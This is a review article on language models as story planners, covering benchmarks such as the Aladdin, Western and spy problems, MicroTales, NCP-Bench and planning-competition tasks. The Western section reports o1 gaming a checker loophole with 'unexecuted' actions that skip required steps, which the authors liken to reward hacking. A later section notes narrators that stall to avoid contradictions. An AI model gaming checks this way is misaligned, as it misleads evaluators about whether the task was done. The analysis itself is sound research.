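In a chain, though, each person has only one servant to pass the order to. With two layers of two servants, the king can give his order to one who has no way of getting it to Aladdin. If everybody has just one superior, a model can easily avoid this by starting with Aladdin and tracing whom each person is loyal to, up to the king. Branching would do little harm to a model that always did this, so o1 probably didn't.

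Wang and Kreminski also compared Aladdin with the spy story at a similar size. Aladdin with one steward has 666 ground actions, and a 10 by 10 spy map has 608. o1 did much better on the spy map, even though a typical plan for it has about 23 actions. They conclude that intentional planning is itself hard for the model, apart from the size of the problem.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of motives, because the Aladdin story also has more types of action and more characters who act. The failed plans are better evidence. Most of o1's failed Aladdin plans were causally sound, meaning that every action was possible and the ending was right, but some actions lacked a reason. If that holds for the original story, at least 23 of o1's 30 plans were causally sound, compared with the 14 that passed the full test.

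### Motives that nobody supplied

In one failure that Wang and Kreminski describe, Aladdin feels threatened by the dragon and kills it, which is allowed. He then takes the lamp and casts a love spell, although nothing has given him a reason to do either. The models often relied on motives from outside the plan, despite instructions not to. On the spy maps, by contrast, o1 rarely made up a path that wasn't in the prompt.

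Wang and Kreminski suspect the training data is the cause. Stories describe what characters do but often leave out why, and many authors keep motives ambiguous on purpose. A model trained on such stories may have had little practice at tracking motives exactly.

Human readers also fill in missing motives. Riedl and Young split 32 computer science students into two groups. One group read the Aladdin story with its motives, and the other read an ordinary planner's version without them. Both then rated answers to questions such as why Aladdin killed the dragon, from 1 (very bad) to 4 (very good). A psychological model of how people understand stories predicted which answers they would rate highly. Those answers averaged 3.20 when the story included motives and 2.99 when it didn't, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Riedl and Young noticed that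 students tended to accept a motive as long as nothing in the story counted against it. A language model trained on human writing could easily have the same habit.

The models may also be misreading the technical definition of "intentional", a possibility Wang and Kreminski raise too. Because the word has an everyday meaning, a model might treat a story that merely makes sense as meeting the definition. For example, an ordinary reader sees a motive when the steward passes on a request, but that motive doesn't count under the strict conditions.

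On the original story, o1 succeeded in nearly half of its 30 attempts, all of which used the same definition. If it had misunderstood the definition, it should have failed almost every time, because a 12-step plan is unlikely to contain all the necessary orders and frights by luck. So o1 and Claude 3.7 probably understood the definition but applied it unreliably. Misreading is still a plausible explanation for the four models that scored zero. It could also explain o1's sharp drop once there was a steward, if o1 let Aladdin deliver the lamp directly.

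Researchers could learn more by having the models write down the goal behind each action and the event that gave rise to that goal. A model that named an event missing from its plan would be filling gaps as readers do, while one that named an event in the plan that didn't meet the conditions would be misreading the definition.

Changing the names might also help, because the models may be drawing on the Aladdin story they already know. In the Disney film, Aladdin keeps the lamp and uses its magic to court Jasmine, much as in the failed plan. If the models failed this way less often when a knight called Robert and a cursed teapot replaced Aladdin and the lamp, the familiar story would be part of the cause.

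### When common sense helps a planner

A similar experiment with names already exists, though the language model's task was easier. In *Large Language Models as Narrative Planning Search Guides*, Farrell and Ware (2024) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to guide a story planner. At each point in the search, their program described the story so far and prompted the model for two things that could happen next. The suggestions didn't have to be possible. The program compared them with the possible actions and tried the closest matches first.

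They tested this on 15 small story problems and analysed the 13 that the guided search could solve within its limits. In all 13, it found a solution after trying fewer partial stories than a blind search that tried shorter stories before longer ones. In a detective story called Basketball, the guided search tried 31 partial stories and the blind search tried 1,262. A larger share of the actions the guided search tried were ones the characters had reason to take, 90% in Basketball against 17% for the blind search.

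The guidance helped less with the spy story. The search still finished sooner, after 60 partial stories instead of 326, but only 25% of them made sense for the characters, compared with 44% in the blind search. Farrell and Ware point out that the spy story is mostly a matter of finding a route, where knowing how people behave doesn't help much.

*Planning Stories Neurally* (2024), a preprint, then scrambled the names in a story about a hero who needs medicine, leaving the rules unchanged, and ran each version ten times. In the scrambled version, a bandit wanted to have some dirt at a basketball court. With the original names, the guided search needed 28 partial stories on average, and 75% of them made sense. With the scrambled names, it needed 72, and only 33% made sense, slightly worse than the blind search.

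So GPT-3.5 was using its knowledge of heroes and medicine, and this helped. This is compatible with Wang and Kreminski's finding that prior knowledge can mislead a model, because the two tasks tolerate mistakes differently. A bad suggestion about where to look only wastes a little time, since the program still checks the rules, but one motive borrowed from common sense ruins a plan that the model writes in full.

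Language models have been less useful when asked for exact estimates. In *Language Models as Narrative Planning Heuristics*, Senanayake and Ware (2025) tried them in place of the rules of thumb that planners use to judge which unfinished plans look promising. The models rarely beat those rules.

### Asking a model, and then readers, what makes sense

In *Narrative Planning Using LLMs as a Model of Action Believability*, Senanayake, Ware and Birchmeier (2026) had language models decide whether a character has a reason to act, the task o1 struggled with. They started from Sabre, the Kentucky planner, which justifies each action by searching for a plan the character could have in mind.

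Their new planner, Halberd, instead describes the situation to a language model, lists every possible next action, and has the model pick the ones that make sense given what the characters want and believe. When Tom reaches the market in the story about his grandmother's medicine, the model should keep "Tom buys the potion" and drop "the merchant attacks Tom". Halberd then searches only the actions the model kept, so it can miss a solution if the model drops a necessary one.

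Senanayake and colleagues tried to get 25 stories from each of four freely available models. None produced all 25. All four failed the harder variants of a fantasy story about a dragon, for example. A program checked whether Sabre could have justified each action in the finished stories. The share of actions that passed was 70% for Llama 3.3, 73% for each of two Qwen 3 models, and 85% for GPT-OSS, the only model that reasoned at length before answering.

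Even an 85% chance of getting each action right would be too low for Wang and Kreminski's test. If a model's mistakes were independent, it would get all the actions right in only 14% of its 12-action plans.

Halberd wasn't faster either. Sabre looked at about 7.4 million partial stories in three hours, while the quickest version of Halberd took nearly five hours to look at only about 4,300, because each call to the language model took seconds.

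Senanayake and colleagues also asked readers whether the stories made sense, a judgment that Wang and Kreminski's checker can't make. They showed about 50 people stories by Sabre or by Halberd with one of the Qwen 3 models, and asked them to mark actions that didn't make sense. Readers accepted 79% of Sabre's actions and 68% of Halberd's. They therefore rejected about a fifth of the actions that Sabre's formal approach had justified. Readers agreed with one another only slightly more often than chance, so neither percentage is a precise measure of what makes sense.

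In a separate experiment, another group of about 50 people chose between a Sabre story and a Halberd story from the same domain. They preferred Sabre's 90 times and Halberd's 89 times, but their preferences differed widely between domains. Readers preferred Sabre by 32 to 12 for the detective story, and Halberd by 31 to 12 for a story about lovers who give gifts and tell lies.

Readers may therefore be puzzled by a plan that satisfies the formal conditions, or find nothing wrong with one that breaks them. Some of o1's 16 failures on Aladdin might pass as good stories, especially if the missing motive is one that readers would supply without noticing. Nobody has shown those plans to readers, so the share that would bother them is unknown.

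## The Western: a conflict among a growing number of characters

The Western is the third story that Wang and Kreminski scaled up. It comes from researchers who wanted characters to be able to try and fail. Riedl and Young's rules, which the Aladdin story follows, don't allow this because they require every character who forms a plan to carry it through.

Ware, Young and colleagues (2013), in *A Computational Model of Plan-Based Narrative Conflict at the Fabula Level*, tell the Western with four characters. A snake bites a boy, Timmy. His father, Hank, steals medicine from the shopkeeper, Carl, at the general store. Hank intends to go home and heal his son, but the theft gives the sheriff, William, a reason to kill him. William comes to the store and shoots Hank dead, and Carl takes the medicine back.

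Under Riedl and Young's rules, Hank's theft has no reason, because he never heals Timmy. Ware and colleagues solve this with unexecuted actions, which a character intends but never takes. "Hank heals Timmy" stays in the plan, marked as unexecuted, and explains the theft without changing the world. An unexecuted action also can't supply a fact that an executed action needs, a rule Ware and Young (2011) had already set out in *CPOCL*. If Hank only intends to steal the medicine, he can't then use it.

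### Which actions conflict

Ordinary planners try to remove clashes. If one action would undo a fact that a later action needs, the planner moves or replaces one of them. Ware and colleagues deliberately keep some of these clashes. By their definition, which Wang and Kreminski adopt, a plan contains a conflict when four things hold:

- An action *a*<sub>1</sub> makes a fact *p* true, and a later action *a*<sub>2</sub> needs *p*.
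- Another action, *a*<sub>0</sub>, falls between them and makes *p* false.
- *a*<sub>2</sub> belongs to one character's plan, and *a*<sub>0</sub> belongs to another character's plan or to a different plan of the same character.
- At least one of *a*<sub>2</sub> and *a*<sub>0</sub> is unexecuted.

The last condition keeps the story possible. If Carl takes the medicine back, Hank can't also use it.

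Carl taking back the medicine conflicts with Hank healing Timmy. The theft (*a*<sub>1</sub>) gives Hank the medicine (*p*), which he needs for the healing (*a*<sub>2</sub>). Carl takes it back (*a*<sub>0</sub>) between the two, so the healing never happens.

In one version of the story from Ware's *A Plan-Based Model of Conflict for Narrative Reasoning and Generation*, Hank steals the medicine and heals Timmy before the sheriff shoots Hank. The healing and the shooting don't conflict, because both happen and the shooting comes too late to affect the healing, which needed Hank to be alive. If the sheriff shoots first, the healing goes unexecuted and the two actions do conflict.

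A reader might still see a conflict in the first version, since Hank surely wanted to live. Ware's full model accounts for this by giving characters placeholder plans to keep what they already have, including their lives. Wang and Kreminski don't mention such placeholders.

A character can also be in conflict with himself. In another version, a snake bites Hank too, and he has to choose whether to use the only dose on himself or his son.

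Ware and colleagues compared their definition with readers' judgments. They showed 27 people up to three short stories, with thought bubbles for the characters' plans, and asked them to list the conflicts. Every conflict that enough readers reported (at least 12 readers, or 48%, for the Western) met the definition, but so did some that few readers noticed. For example, William's plan to take the medicine from Hank at the store conflicts with Hank's plan to leave for the ranch, because William can take it only if both men are at the store. Readers apparently don't think about actions in such detail. The definition is broader than most people's idea of a conflict, which gives a language model more ways to satisfy it.

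### Six models on the original story

Wang and Kreminski's version has four characters, four places and one kind of object. The characters can move, take things, kill and heal, and snakes can bite them. The shortest plan that contains a conflict has six steps. Each model made 30 attempts in single-prompt mode, and the prompt explained both intentional plans and conflict. The models also had to mark each deliberate action as executed or unexecuted.

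| Model | Valid plans |
|---|---|
| o1 | 20 of 30 |
| Claude 3.7 | 6 of 30 |
| o1-mini | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 3 of 30 |
| Claude 3.5 | 2 of 30 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 of 30 |

o1 succeeded 20 times in 30, so its true success rate could be from about 49% to 81%. It was clearly the best of the six models on this story. The differences among o1-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 could be due to chance.

Those three models never solved Aladdin, but each solved the Western at least twice, even though a Western plan needs a conflict as well as proper motives. One likely reason is that the Western's shortest plan is only half as long as Aladdin's, so there are fewer steps to get wrong. The rules for unexecuted actions are also looser than those for ordinary ones.

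### Twelve adventurers and eleven doses

To make the story larger, Wang and Kreminski removed the parent and the sheriff and placed *n* adventurers at random on a 5 by 5 grid with the general store at its centre. A snake can bite each adventurer once. Each can get one dose of medicine from the store to heal themselves, but the store has only *n* − 1 doses. A conflict therefore requires all *n* adventurers to be bitten, reach the store and try to get a dose.

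With two adventurers, Ann and Ben, and one dose, a valid story can go like this:

1. A snake bites Ann. She walks to the store and takes the dose.
2. A snake bites Ben. He walks to the store and intends to take a dose, but none is left. (The taking is unexecuted.)

The store has a dose at the start. Ann's action conflicts with Ben's because Ben's requires the store to have a dose, and Ann's leaves it without one.

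The problem has 3(*n* + 1)² + 26(*n* + 1) ground actions. There are *n* + 1 characters, counting the shopkeeper. Each can move to any of 25 cells or suffer a snakebite, which gives the 26(*n* + 1) term. Each can also take medicine from, kill or heal any character, which gives the 3(*n* + 1)² term.

Walking to the store takes one or two moves. If the adventurers start evenly spread over the grid and can move diagonally, the average is about 1.7. Adding a bite and an attempt to get medicine for each adventurer gives a rough plan length:

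| Adventurers | Doses | Ground actions | Rough plan length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 105 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 152 | 11 |
| 10 | 9 | 649 | 37 |
| 12 | 11 | 845 | 44 |

Adding adventurers mainly raises the number of storylines the model has to track in parallel. Navigation stays easy because nobody is ever far from the store. Each new adventurer repeats the same short errand, and the errands don't affect one another until the medicine runs out. A person could write them one after another and keep count of the doses.

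The conflict doesn't become richer, since the quarrel is always over the last dose. Ware and colleagues describe conflicts by properties such as how evenly matched the two sides are. In their example, Hank's plan is certain to work if nobody interferes, while William's gunfight has a 50% chance of success. Hank's side of the balance is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67. Wang and Kreminski's checker tests only whether a conflict exists.

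### Two sharp drops

Wang and Kreminski tested only o1 on the larger versions. Its success rate fell sharply from two adventurers to three, declined more slowly up to ten, and fell sharply again from ten to twelve. They think the first drop probably came from conflicts among more than two parties and the last from the model's context limit, the maximum amount of text it can handle at once. They didn't test either explanation.

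Small mistakes adding up can't fully explain how o1's success rate changes with the number of adventurers. If o1 got each adventurer's storyline right 95% of the time, independently of the others, its success rate would be about 90% with two adventurers, 86% with three, 60% with ten and 54% with twelve. This could produce the slow decline in the middle but not a sharp drop at either end.

The multi-party explanation for the first drop is plausible because the definition describes a clash between two plans. With two adventurers and one dose, one character taking the medicine is enough to thwart the other, so a model can copy the pattern from the prompt. With three adventurers and two doses, no single action uses up the medicine, so the model has to work out that two adventurers must get their doses before the third has a problem.

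A simple test of this would be to give o1 three adventurers and only one dose. The problem would have as many characters as before, but a conflict would need only two of them. If success returned to the level of the two-adventurer version, the multi-party conflict would have caused the drop. If success stayed low, the extra character would be enough to cause it.

The explanation for the second drop is weaker. A length limit does cause a sudden drop, since an answer either fits or doesn't, but going from ten adventurers to twelve lengthens the plan by only about a fifth and adds little text to the prompt. The limit could explain the drop only if o1's written working was already close to it at ten. Counting the answers that broke off before the plan was complete would show whether the limit was responsible. If many broke off, a model with more room might handle more adventurers.

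The failed plans in the larger versions also skipped steps, as failed plans for the spy maps had. Their outlines usually made sense, with characters going to the store or trying to get medicine.

### Taking medicine without walking to the store

Some of o1's plans satisfied the rules without telling the intended story. Wang and Kreminski compare these plans to reward hacking, which means exploiting a scoring rule instead of doing the task it is meant to measure.

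The main loophole comes from a simplification in their checker. An unexecuted action must have a motive, but its preconditions don't have to hold. The definition also allows both of the clashing actions to be unexecuted. Together, these two rules let a model write a much shorter story about Ann and Ben:

1. A snake bites Ann.
2. A snake bites Ben.
3. Ann intends to take the dose. (Unexecuted.)
4. Ben intends to take the dose. (Unexecuted.)

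Ann and Ben both have a reason to want the medicine, and if Ann took it, none would be left for Ben. Neither has moved, and in Wang and Kreminski's words, they are "thinking about" taking it. The trick removes the walking, which is one of the few things that can go wrong.

Ware's rules close this loophole by requiring every precondition of an unexecuted action to have a source, either in the starting state or in an earlier action. Hank's planned healing is acceptable because he was alive at the start, Timmy was sick, and the theft gave Hank the medicine. Another character may then create conflict by undoing one of these facts. Ann and Ben's intentions fail this test because neither has ever been at the store. If both walked there first, the story would pass as a kind of stand-off, even if neither took the dose.

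Wang and Kreminski don't say how many of o1's successes depended on this trick, so its success curve combines plans that use the trick with plans that don't. Rescoring the same plans with Ware's stricter rule could lower the curve but not raise it, because the rule would accept no plan that the current checker rejects. If o1 used the trick more often as the number of adventurers grew, the slow decline between three and ten adventurers would become steeper.

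Rescoring would also be somewhat unfair, since o1 might have walked the characters to the store if the prompt had required it. The walk takes only a move or two, and o1 managed much longer routes on the spy maps. It would be better to add the stricter rule to both the prompt and the checker and run the model again.

The loophole also affects the comparison between stories. Wang and Kreminski found that o1 did somewhat better on the Western than on Aladdin, even at similar numbers of ground actions (for example, 649 for the Western with ten adventurers and 666 for Aladdin with one steward). They think this suggests that o1 handles motives worse than conflict. But Aladdin has no unexecuted actions, so every action in it must be possible. Part of the Western's advantage may come from the looser checking.

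Wang and Kreminski conclude that planning a conflict is harder than ordinary planning, because o1 did worse on the Western than on spy maps of similar size. The Western with twelve adventurers has about as many ground actions (845) as the spy story on a 12 by 12 map (872), but its plan is roughly 44 actions long, while the spy's is about 27. The difference in length alone could account for some of the gap.

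Some plans took a cruder shortcut and used up the medicine by having one adventurer bitten or healed repeatedly, without involving anyone else. This breaks the rule of one bite and one dose per adventurer.

### Strange plans that are valid

One of o1's plans for the original story was odd but didn't exploit a loophole. The parent took the medicine from the child to heal the child, which conflicts with the child's own intention to keep and use the medicine. Wang and Kreminski see this plan as evidence that o1 can set aside common sense and work strictly within the given rules. On Aladdin, however, o1 kept bringing in motives from outside the problem.

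Ware and colleagues had similarly warned that if a planner must always include a conflict, its characters may go out of their way to create a needless one. They suggest that in such cases the author should change the starting state or the goal.

Planners that don't use language models also find strange solutions. Ware gave Glaive a fuller version of the Western, in which the story must end with Timmy dead and Hank tied up. In Glaive's solution, a snake bites Timmy, who then ties up his father, Hank. Timmy plans to drag Hank to the store, tie up Carl, take the medicine and heal himself, but he dies first. The rules let a character travel by forcing a captive along, so tying up Hank is a step towards the medicine. Unlike the characters who only think about taking a dose, Timmy could have carried out his whole plan if he had lived.

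Glaive found this story in 28.4 seconds. Wang and Kreminski cite that time to show that planners are still faster than language models, since o1 took about 70 seconds on their Western. These times understate the gap, because Ware's version has 632 ground actions and theirs has 68.

### Claude 3.7 and the meaning of failure

Claude 3.7 did about as well as o1 on the first two stories, but it solved the Western in only 6 of 30 attempts, while o1 solved it in 20. Wang and Kreminski think Claude 3.7 misunderstood unexecuted actions, which in their version are actions that would fail if the character attempted them. It tended to choose actions that a storyteller could describe as failing. For example, a writer might have the sheriff shoot at the parent and miss. But under the rules, the parent dies if the sheriff is able to shoot, so the model can't mark the shooting as unexecuted.

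Claude 3.7 relied on an everyday idea of failure that the rules don't recognise, whereas o1's shortcut relied on the rules where they differ from everyday sense. An adventurer who intends to take medicine from a store on the other side of the map would certainly fail if they tried. The plan therefore meets Wang and Kreminski's definition, although no other character causes the failure.

Ware's definition is looser than theirs on this point. An unexecuted action is one that never happens, even if it was possible. In one of Ware's example stories, the sheriff intends to shoot Hank for the theft. The sheriff is healthy and armed, so nothing prevents him, but he never does it, and Hank heals Timmy. The shooting still counts as part of a conflict because it would have stopped the healing.

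Some of Claude 3.7's 24 failures might therefore pass under Ware's rules, but o1's plans with imaginary trips to the store would not. Wang and Kreminski describe those trips only in the larger versions of the story, so most of o1's 20 successes on the original may still count. Rescoring both models' plans by Ware's rules would show how much of the gap between them comes from the choice of definition.

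## MicroTales and NCP-Bench: story benchmarks with more to vary than size

Researchers created the spy story, Aladdin and the Western each to demonstrate one feature of storytelling, and Wang and Kreminski's versions grow in only one or two ways. *MicroTales* (Ware and Siler, 2025) provides a single medieval world in which the map, cast, items, types of action and goals can all vary separately. Ware and Siler had both worked on Sabre, the planner whose characters can hold wrong beliefs.

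MicroTales is a set of rules for story problems. Each problem is a short file that lists places, paths, characters, goals and a set of extensions, which are packages of extra rules. Every problem has five basic actions: walking, picking up, dropping, giving and trading. The Theft extension adds bandits, coins, swords and the action of taking something from another character. Monarchy adds castles, nobles, a crown and the action of crowning oneself. There are 15 extensions and 30 types of action in all. Some extensions need others. For example, Undead, which adds ghosts, requires Violence or Sickness, because without one of them no character could die.

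A program that generates such files to specification would make all this easy to adjust. *Designing a Modular, Scalable Benchmark for Narrative Experience Management*, a November 2025 workshop paper by Siler, Ware and colleagues, lists that program as future work.

### Robin Hood takes the crown

The rule book's main example uses the extensions Crime, Marriage, Monarchy, Theft and Violence. Sherwood Forest has paths to Nottingham Castle, the jail and the abbey, which have no paths to one another.

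| Character | Starting place and items | Wants |
|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood, a bandit | Forest | Coins; to marry Marian |
| Prince John, a noble | Castle, with the crown and a coin | To rule; to marry Marian; his enemies dead |
| The Sheriff, a knight | Castle, with a sword | John to rule; no criminals at large |
| Marian, a noble | Castle, with a coin | To rule |

The author wants Robin and Marian to marry. In a game, the player would control Robin, and a program or a human game master would control everybody else. Ware and Siler give this ten-action story as one possible solution:

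1. Robin walks to the castle, takes the crown from John and crowns himself king. (3 actions)
2. The Sheriff arrests him and sends him to jail. (1 action)
3. Marian walks to the forest and unlocks the jail. (2 actions)
4. Robin walks to the forest and on to the abbey. (2 actions)
5. Marian walks to the abbey and marries him. (2 actions)

Marian frees Robin for her own reasons. The rules count a monarch's spouse as ruling, so marrying the new king makes her queen.

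By a rough count from the rules, the Robin Hood problem has about 390 ground actions, nearly the same as the 392 in the 8 by 8 spy map, but it has 16 types of action and the map has four. On the map, a model mostly has to check whether two cells connect. The ten-action story above uses six types of action, each with its own preconditions, and some have side effects. Taking the crown makes Robin a criminal. Releasing a criminal makes Marian one too, which gives the Sheriff a reason to arrest her on the way to her wedding.

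The characters' goals also clash. Robin and John both want to marry Marian, and the Sheriff wants John on the throne that Robin has just taken. In the larger Aladdin problems, by contrast, every servant in the chain passes on the same wish.

### A soft lock worked by hand

A soft lock is a state from which the goal can no longer be reached, in a problem that was solvable at the start. The larger spy maps have no soft locks as long as the agent can walk back from a wrong turn. Ware and Siler allow soft locks on purpose because stories often contain actions that nobody can undo.

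The Sheriff can cause one after Robin steals the crown. He can arrest Robin, as in the plan above, or attack him. One attack hurts Robin and a second kills him. Under the rules, a dead criminal and a jailed one are equally good for law and order, which is the Sheriff's goal, so only somebody who looks ahead to the wedding has a reason to prefer the arrest.

Suppose the Sheriff attacks twice. Proving that the story is now stuck doesn't require a search through every remaining state:

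1. The goal is for Robin and Marian to be married. Only the marrying action can bring that about, and it requires both of them to be alive.
2. Robin is dead, so some action would first have to bring him back to life.
3. Three actions in this problem change a character's health. Attacking and dying lower it. Recovering raises it, but only for a character who is hurt.
4. Nothing can revive Robin, so the wedding can never happen.

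Adding extensions wouldn't fix the story. The Healing extension works only on hurt characters. The Undead extension could bring Robin back as a ghost, but ghosts can't marry.

In a second case, one line of the file decides whether the story can still reach its goal. Suppose John gets Marian to the abbey first and marries her. A character can have only one spouse, and a marriage ends only when one partner dies. With Violence switched on, Robin could take the Sheriff's sword, attack John twice and marry the widow. Without Violence, nobody in this problem can die, so the marriage is permanent and the wedding is a soft lock. A model can't tell the two versions apart by knowing how such stories usually go, so it has to work out what the rules allow later.

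Step-by-step feedback gives little protection against permanent mistakes. The simulator in Wang and Kreminski's tests reports whether an action is possible, and both of the Sheriff's attacks are. By the time a later action fails, the mistake can't be undone. GPT-4o's indecisive moves on the spy maps only used up extra turns, but one careless legal move here can make the problem unsolvable. Programs that explore by acting at random are vulnerable to the same mistake. A classical planner is less affected because it searches before anyone acts and can abandon a dead branch, although it may waste time there if it doesn't recognise that the branch is dead.

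### Rules without a score

Robin and Marian can also marry in four actions. Robin walks to the abbey, Marian walks to the forest and then to the abbey, and they marry. Every precondition holds, but Marian wants only to rule, and Robin isn't king, so she gains nothing from marrying him.

Users of MicroTales decide whether this counts as a solution. Ware and Siler define the world exactly but deliberately leave open what makes a good story, so that researchers with different theories of storytelling can work in the same world. A theory of good stories can't be tested in a world that permits only good ones. An action's preconditions therefore cover little more than what is physically possible, and a character who longs for riches can give away their last coin.

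In Ware and Siler's longest example, the Sheriff, who wants no criminals at large, steals the crown back from Robin to return it to John, and then intends to arrest himself for the theft. Ware and Siler ask whether that makes sense and leave the answer to the storyteller. Users can also replace the story's assumption that characters notice only what happens where they are.

A story can be good without meeting the goals in the file. Ware and Siler keep the goals because they force a storyteller to look ahead, and because players need to know what the characters want in order to guess what they will do.

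The openness makes it harder to compare models. One laboratory could accept any sequence of possible actions that ends in the wedding, and the four-action story would pass. Another could require a motive for every action, as Wang and Kreminski did for Aladdin, and the same story would fail. Their success rates would differ even if the models were equally good. The laboratories could also use different test problems, since Ware and Siler warn that many problems will have no solution, or none worth telling, and encourage people to select problems by hand. A fair comparison needs a published set of problems and an agreed measure, and the rule book provides neither. It does provide enough for a program to check whether each action was physically possible and whether the goal was met.

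Nobody seems to have published results for language models on MicroTales, so we don't know how much soft locks or clashing goals would lower their scores.

### NCP-Bench: a hundred films and a difficult player

Another recent benchmark, NCP-Bench, does have results, but it increases the length of the conversation instead of the size of the world. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) had language models act as game masters for stories based on 100 film synopses. The benchmark is named after the skill it tests, Narrative Commitment Preservation.

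For each film, a language model turned the synopsis into three lists, which human experts reviewed. The first contains the facts at the start of the story, about 17 on average. The second contains about 15 plot points in order. The third contains about 12 commitments, which are rules that something must stay true for a while, that one event must come before another, or that the player must achieve something.

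In each turn, the player sends a message and the narrator, the model under test, replies. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash plays the player, with instructions to be difficult while staying inside the story. In *Iron Man*, for example, the player might try to fly away in the armour before anybody has built it. Gemini also checks each reply for contradictions of the listed facts, broken commitments, and failure to respond to what the player did. If a second check confirms a problem, the story ends. Otherwise, the checker updates the list of facts and play continues, up to 100 turns.

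Ma and colleagues ran each of six models on all 100 films:

| Narrator | Average turns before the story ended | Plot points completed | Stories with a contradicted fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 66% |

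After 20 turns, 42% of GPT-5.2's stories were still intact, the best result of the six models. Across all 600 runs, only 3.5% reached turn 100 without a problem, and only a few achieved every required goal.

GPT-5.2's stories that survived the early turns had a lower risk per turn later on. A constant risk of about 4% per turn would fit the 42% figure, but the stories would then have lasted about 23 turns on average, and they lasted nearly 33. One likely reason the risk fell is that little was happening in the stories. In *Iron Man*, GPT-5.2 lasted 73 turns but reached only the first of 13 plot points. DeepSeek's stories ended about twice as early on average but had covered more of the plot. A narrator can avoid contradictions by stalling, so the survival curve needs to be read alongside the progress figures.

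The difficult player causes some of the failures. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a cooperative player, its stories lasted 46 turns on average instead of 22, and 19 of them reached the limit instead of 3. Even so, 56% of the stories contained a contradicted fact, and none achieved all the required goals.

Many of the contradictions concern something the model had just read, because the prompt gives the narrator the current facts and the commitments. This makes forgetting a less convincing explanation, though Ma and colleagues partly blame the need to reconstruct the state of the world from the conversation at every turn. They also tested HiAgent, which organises and compresses a model's memory of past events, with GPT-4o-mini. Broken commitments fell from 26% of stories to 4%, but replies that ignored the player rose from 13% to 38%, perhaps because the summaries lost details of what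 the player had done.

A language model is a less reliable judge than a logic solver. When GPT-4o-mini narrated, three checking models found contradicted facts in similar shares of stories (60%, 64% and 67%), but their figures for broken commitments ranged from 26% to 41%. Human experts reviewed 100 results and disputed four. The checker therefore seems good enough to show that the models fail often, but not to measure small differences between them.

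A human author narrated *Iron Man* for the same kind of player and reached all 13 plot points in 19 turns without a contradiction. This shows that a person can do the task, but one film and one narrator are too few to estimate how often people would succeed.

### Keeping a story straight and finding a plan

A planning problem comes with complete rules, and the difficulty is finding the plan. A narrator in NCP-Bench already has the plot points in order, but it doesn't control the player, who chooses half of what happens. It also has no complete set of rules, since nobody has listed everything that can happen in a film. Each reply adds facts that later replies must respect. More turns therefore mean more chances to make a mistake and more facts to contradict, whereas a larger planning problem means more possibilities to consider before the first move.

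The errors can still look alike. In a story based on *Alien*, the list of facts put the captain, Dallas, on the bridge, but the narrator then had him standing in a doorway without saying how he got there. The failed spy plans have the same kind of gap when the agent jumps between unconnected cells. A model that writes flawless plans on a large grid would presumably make this mistake less often, but it could still fail NCP-Bench by giving in to a player who insists they have a key that the story has put elsewhere.

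Looking ahead matters most for the required goals. Under its instructions, the checker counts a reply as a broken commitment if it makes such a goal impossible, which amounts to a soft lock. In a film story, the checker has to judge this from the text, and a clever narrator might find a way out that the checker missed. In the Robin Hood problem, four lines of reasoning are enough to establish whether the goal is still possible. A MicroTales game with a language model controlling John, Marian and the Sheriff would keep NCP-Bench's unpredictable player and let a program determine exactly which move made the wedding impossible.

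## Planning-competition tasks: language models against classical planners

Planning researchers had their own test problems long before language models existed. The most familiar is Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put one down, lift one off another block, or stack one on another. It holds one block at a time and can only take a block with nothing on top of it. Much of the early evidence that language models can't plan came from this puzzle.

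### Failing with five blocks

PlanBench, the older test set from 2023, uses at most five blocks in its Blocksworld tasks, and none of them needs more than 16 steps. Language models of the time couldn't solve such tasks reliably. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) reviews the argument that followed. Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that the models retrieved something that resembled a plan instead of working out how each action changes the world. Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model can help other programs plan but can't write correct plans alone, because it has no internal model of the world.

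Some of the models' worst results came from changing the names in the puzzle, which leaves its moves and solutions the same. Early models failed almost completely on the renamed version. Prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning and extra training on planning examples didn't change the overall result.

These findings were accurate for the models of the time, but some of the broader conclusions about language models in general have not held up. In the 360-task test by Corrêa and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved no tasks, GPT-4.1 solved 20 and GPT-5 solved 205. Corrêa and colleagues think GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning probably explains the jump.

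### Eight domains from the 2023 competition

Corrêa and colleagues first posted their comparison in November 2025 and have since added newer models. They use 360 tasks, 45 in each of eight domains. The tasks follow the International Planning Competition, in which research groups enter classical planners.

The tasks were written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the notation that planners normally read. One file gives the actions with their preconditions and effects, and another gives the objects, the starting state and the goal. The language models received both files, two worked examples from other domains, and a checklist of common mistakes. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write a search program and run it.

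Three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each task. Earlier studies used LAMA for comparison more often than any other planner. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu each won a section of the 2023 competition.

| Solver | Type | Tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Language model | 245 |
| Scorpion Maidu | Classical planner | 234 |
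| Gemini 3 Pro | Language model | 233 |
| DecStar | Classical planner | 227 |
| GPT-5 | Language model | 205 |
| LAMA | Classical planner | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Language model | 161 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Language model | 157 |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 20 |
| GPT-3.5 | Language model | 0 |

The largest tasks are far bigger than any of the story problems. Blocksworld with *n* blocks has 2*n*² ground actions, because the hand can pick up or put down each block and can stack it on, or lift it off, each of the others. A task with 477 blocks therefore has 455,058 ground actions, compared with 1,544 on the largest spy map.

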